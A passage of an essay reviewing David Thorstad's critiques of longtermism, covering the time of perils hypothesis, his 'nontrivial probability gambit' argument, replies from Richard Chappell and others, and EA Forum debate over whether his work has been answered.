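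Thorstad finished the series in 2024, so it doesn't cover later evidence. The strongest evidence against him would be that AI is speeding up AI research and that the speed-up sustains itself. If AI doubles the speed of research, and the better AI that results soon doubles it again, growth can keep accelerating. But if each further gain takes much more research than the one before, the same process could produce one or two doublings and then slow down. A single speed-up would therefore weaken his complaint that the hypothesis lacks support, but it wouldn't establish the hypothesis.

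The speed of AI progress also matters to the argument of *High risk, low reward*. If AI could soon manage the other dangers, the perilous period might last less than a century, and in Thorstad's own model, reducing risk is worth most when that period is short. But the risk after that period would also have to be tiny, and pessimists such as Ord think AI itself is one of the largest risks.

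## How the posts reach the EA Forum, and a dispute that followed

Someone other than Thorstad usually posted the full Reflective Altruism posts that appear on the EA Forum. He wrote the announcement and the updates of May 2023 and December 2024 himself, but he did not want to copy everything across because he wanted to be, and be seen as, independent.

In *Blog update*, Thorstad wrote that readers had copied his work before and that he had been glad to see it. On his Forum profile, he says that he tries to post there when possible and always appreciates cross-posts. So other people largely decide which of his posts appear on the Forum, and sometimes how to introduce them.

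One of these people was Evan Gaensbauer, who shared Thorstad's 2024 post about the blogger Scott Alexander and race science. Someone in a private message group wanted the post on the Forum but didn't want to submit it, so Gaensbauer volunteered. He wrote a summary without checking it with Thorstad, and also put the link on LessWrong. Forum readers left more than 20 comments within several weeks, and many voted the post down. Gaensbauer suspected that some of the downvoters just wanted to keep the subject away from effective altruism. But he also thought Thorstad had taken an old joke by Alexander too seriously and had spent too little time showing that the views he criticised were false. The most upvoted comment, by Forum user David Mathers, was mainly about Alexander's readers, most of whom seem to reject those views.

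By mid-December 2025, someone was copying posts in full to the EA Forum under the name "Unofficial Reflective Altruism Cross-Poster". They started the epistemics series with its first part, which Thorstad had published more than two and a half years earlier. A note under the copied text says the account is not affiliated with Thorstad or his blog, and directs readers to the original if they want to comment there.

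In March 2026, Thorstad did post one full essay himself, *Getting it right (Part 4)*, the post on criticism. On 11 April 2026 it had a score of 62, but the only comment was an automatic summary.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

*Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025), drew more discussion. The unofficial cross-poster put it on the Forum on 26 December 2025, the day it appeared on the blog, and five days later its score was 34.

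Thorstad discusses a way of defending longtermism that he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. He has argued that claims such as the time of perils hypothesis are implausible to begin with and lack enough evidence to overcome that. A longtermist could respond with better evidence. The gambit is instead to give the claim a small but useful probability, such as 1 per cent, and argue that the stakes are large enough for that to suffice.

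He takes one example from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who starts with an estimate that 10^52 happy people could live in the future. If that estimate has a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, the expected number is still 10^48. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then save 10^28 lives in expectation. Even if Thorstad's arguments show that lowering the risk is a hundred times less valuable, it would still be worth 10^26 lives.

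Thorstad's first objection is that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. He compares the tactic to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth taking. A sceptic can reply that there might be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's own examples are a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever and one in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living things. Inventing a kind dictator to balance the cruel one would be a silly response. He thinks the only way forward is to argue about how likely each scenario is.

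He then argues that most bold claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because many of them exclude one another and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. He is willing to put the claim about carols below 10^-100. The time of perils hypothesis is more plausible, but the versions that yield the largest values require existential risk to be perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10^-15.

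His last objection is that longtermists can't keep answering him by pointing to a small chance that he is wrong. He had explained this on the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, and its co-host Leah Pierson later posted the passage on the Forum. Longtermists might say that their best projects are 10 or 15 orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. If they allow only a 10^-8 chance that he is wrong about future population, they lose eight of those zeros. If they allow only a 10^-9 chance that he is wrong about the time of perils, they lose nine more. Their projects would still come out ahead after either loss alone, but together the losses come to 17 zeros, which is more than they started with. He calls this strategy "shedding zeroes", and it is central to his planned book, *Beyond longtermism*.

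This works best if the uncertainties are independent. Suppose low risk and a vast population each have a 1 per cent chance. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is one in 10,000. But a civilisation able to keep itself safe for a million years might also be able to support a vast population. If half of the safe futures are also vast ones, the chance of both is one in 200, so the second concession halves the probability instead of dividing it by 100.

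Thorstad adds that the gambit is an even bigger problem for people who don't simply maximise expected value. Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a certain threshold, and Bradley Monton sets his at 5 × 10^-16. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have suggested that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, which is far above that threshold. But if the benefit also depends on a version of the time of perils hypothesis with a one in 100,000 chance, and on a moral theory with a one in a million chance, the combined probability is 10^-16, and Monton would ignore it.

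A similar problem affects Greaves and MacAskill's reply to people who think they have duties other than doing the most good. Their reply is that such duties give way when the stakes are high enough. This requires longtermist projects to be much better than the alternatives, so longtermists can concede fewer orders of magnitude in their estimates of those projects' value. Thorstad is sympathetic to fanaticism, so he offers these points mainly to readers who are not.

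### Chappell's reply

The other main target was the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) had argued that people estimating the value of the future should consider every model they find credible, not just the one they find most likely, because a model with a 1 per cent chance of being right can matter more than all the others put together. He drew on work by Toby Ord and colleagues, who pointed out that when an argument assigns a tiny probability to a disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger.

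In Thorstad's own model, a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth only 0.1v if the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, but 20,000v if it falls to one in a million from the next century onwards. Someone who gives the second scenario only a 1 per cent chance should therefore value the cut at about 200v, two thousand times its value at constant risk.

Chappell thought Thorstad had overlooked this. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper, Thorstad wrote that the time of perils hypothesis "is probably false", and concluded that high risk may count against the overwhelming importance of reducing it. Chappell pointed out that even if the hypothesis is probably false, it could still make reducing risk enormously valuable. To rule that out, Thorstad would need to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

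Chappell commented just over an hour after the copy of *Epistemics (Part 10)* went up. He said Thorstad had misread his essay, which was about how expected value works and used the 1 per cent only as an illustration. He had also allowed for Thorstad's rival gods by saying that high stakes count unless an opposite possibility cancels them out. In a footnote, he had said that people may give a claim a vanishingly low probability if they sincerely think it deserves one.

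He was mostly right about his essay. He did write that the time of perils hypothesis "can (and should)" affect judgements of expected value, which assumes that its probability isn't negligible, and he gave little argument for that assumption. But his main point holds whatever the probability is. Thorstad's description fits Bentham's Bulldog better, since that blogger multiplied enormous populations by probabilities that had hardly any support.

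Another commenter, TFD, thought Chappell had overlooked that many moderately bad outcomes could together offset one very good one, even if none of them was its exact opposite. Chappell replied under his essay that a 1 per cent chance of huge stakes is a large consideration in itself, though others might outweigh it. He said he had meant to offer a rule of thumb for people who can't model every possible future.

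### Writing for philosophers

Thorstad answered on 29 December that he writes differently for different readers. He said academic philosophers already know that uncertainty matters and dislike being told what to think. If he ended a paper by giving the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 10^-100, referees would rightly say that he hadn't supported the figure. So he calls the arguments for it inconclusive and lets readers decide how weak they are. He said most of his academic readers are already more sceptical than he is. One journal editor rejected his paper on power-seeking AI partly because the arguments he was criticising included "silly napkin-math". He urged Chappell to write about their real disagreements and to stop inventing disagreements over elementary mistakes.

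Mathers criticized both. He told Chappell that Thorstad, a trained moral philosopher who had spent years around effective altruism, obviously understood expected value. After rechecking the paper, Mathers conceded that Thorstad had not clearly shown this in it, and guessed that Thorstad had just not been very careful. He told Thorstad that stating a personal probability differs from telling readers how low the probability would have to be for the argument to succeed. Thorstad's point about academic readers explains why he didn't state his own probability, but not why he left out that threshold.

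Thorstad did know about the problem. In an early Forum comment on his argument, he discussed what happens if someone gives the time of perils hypothesis a small but nontrivial probability. He said longtermists might have to give up between three and ten orders of magnitude, and that it matters which version of the hypothesis they mean.

The version matters a great deal. If the risk falls only to 0.1 per cent after this century, the one-tenth cut is worth 20v, and a 1 per cent chance of that scenario raises the cut's expected value from 0.1v to 0.3v. To get the 200v in the earlier example, the later risk has to be a thousand times lower. A reader who gives the modest version a 1 per cent chance need not give the extreme one the same chance. At one in ten million, the extreme version would add only 0.002v.

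### Priors and the burden of proof

The underlying disagreement between Thorstad and Chappell is about how probable the time of perils hypothesis is before anyone argues for it, and who has to do the arguing. Thorstad holds that strong claims about the far future start with a negligible probability, so people who want to use them must supply the evidence. Chappell replied that this was "stacking the deck". He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions implausible, including what he takes to be Thorstad's near certainty that people won't settle other star systems within two thousand years. He thinks anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to give that person a reason.

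Thorstad is right that most detailed stories about the future must be very improbable, but this doesn't show how improbable a broad claim is. Mathers pointed out that risk could fall and stay low in many ways, whereas the carols require one particular future. People also want to avoid disasters, and will probably go on wanting to, but few have any reason to work towards endless carols. Adding conditions does lower the probability, though perhaps not as fast as Thorstad's figures suggest. For four conditions to have a combined probability of 10^-15, their probabilities would have to average about one in 5,600, even assuming that the others hold in each case. Thorstad gives no argument for numbers that small.

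On the other side, Chappell relies on an argument Carl Shulman made in a 2022 Forum comment. According to the Forum's topic page *Time of perils*, Shulman thinks that settlements in space would protect humanity from local disasters, that AI with the right goals would block threats from AI with the wrong ones, and that AI systems could enforce treaties for billions of years. These are at least the kind of reasons Thorstad asks for, but they are brief, and the two about AI concern the defence he set aside in his paper. Until someone argues for that defence at length, readers have little to go on besides their prior beliefs. Mathers suspected that Thorstad was wrong to put the probability extremely low, but was far from sure.

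A reader called tobycrisford had tried to avoid the problem in a comment under Chappell's essay. tobycrisford argued that giving the hypothesis a seemingly modest 10 per cent chance means taking seriously that extinction in, say, the fiftieth century is almost impossible for anyone who gets that far, which can look as overconfident as giving the hypothesis a chance of 10^-20. tobycrisford later withdrew the objection after working out that the risk doesn't have to fall so steeply. The expected length of the future is infinite even if the risk in the Nth century is roughly 1/N.

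The withdrawal may have been too quick, because that total grows extremely slowly. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven in the one after that, and so on, and that every century has the same value v. The expected value of the next billion years is then about 58v, compared with 4v if the risk stays at one in five. The total becomes astronomical within a realistic period only if the risk falls faster or later centuries are worth far more than this one.

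Chappell's method is easier to defend when the competing estimates are close together. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the Forum, considers two estimates of annual extinction risk, 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Humanity would last about 1,000 years on average at the higher rate and 10,000 at the lower. Someone who finds the estimates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, a result that doesn't rely on a tiny probability. It corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent, much closer to the lower estimate.

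### Attention and answers

In *Getting it right (Part 4)*, Thorstad counted at least 115 Forum posts that had discussed his work, including several critical evaluations of his arguments. He also wrote that effective altruists often invite him to speak and come up to him afterwards to continue the discussion. His account is credible because he has little reason to flatter people he criticises so often. But his count doesn't show how many of the posts answered his arguments.

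The reader mhendric had complained about this under the December 2024 update. Thorstad had published in some of the best philosophy journals, yet mhendric saw no sign that Open Philanthropy or the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had changed anything in response. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* seemed to require new calculations that accounted for the risks a project leaves untouched. mhendric hadn't seen any and asked to hear of any that existed.

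Mathers (2025) raised the matter again in May 2025, asking in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether any leading organisation or longtermist had replied to the arguments about background risk and falling birth rates. He saw little point in the movement asking for serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it. The post had a score of 117 on 27 August 2026.

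The highest-scoring answer, at 148 on the same date, came from a commenter called trammell, who knows Thorstad well. In trammell's opinion, other people had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers before he wrote it, so readers who knew the literature saw nothing new and moved on, while newcomers thought nobody had replied.

As an example, trammell cited *The scope of longtermism*, in which Thorstad argues that the best option is rarely the one that is best for the long term. Greaves and MacAskill had already argued that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in the long term as one to a top global health charity does in the short term. If so, longtermism holds whenever someone decides where to give a dollar, because asteroid monitoring is always an option. Thorstad accepts that an early asteroid survey was a good longtermist investment, but trammell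 said he never explains why the same isn't true of asteroid monitoring now.

This is a good objection to that paper, but Mathers had asked about a different one. It also does little to support the projects longtermists usually prefer. Karthik Tadepalli objected that trammell was defending longtermism by pointing to asteroids when most of its supporters work on AI. Trammell replied that the point had been only about Thorstad's paper.

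Ryan Greenblatt's shorter answer addressed both arguments Mathers had asked about. On background risk, he referred to Shulman's comment. On population, he argued that low birth rates are unlikely to last, because people who have more children will make up a growing share of later generations. He added that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds, and that he saw no organised group opposed to this. Another commenter, LeonardDung, recommended a paper by Christian Tarsney that allows for uncertainty about both population growth and the chance of preventing extinction. Tarsney found a strong case for longtermism if people are willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but a less certain one if they aren't. The paper predates Thorstad's posts, so it isn't a direct reply to them.

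A commenter called JWS thought that no major response had appeared, and trammell later agreed that there had been no direct reply. By the time a reply was clearly worthwhile, and Thorstad had made some arguments that trammell considered new, the few people who had worked out the case for longtermism had mostly moved on to AI. Thorstad had also been slow to reply. trammell had emailed him an objection to the time of perils paper the previous November and written again in February, but had heard only that Thorstad was too busy to consider it.
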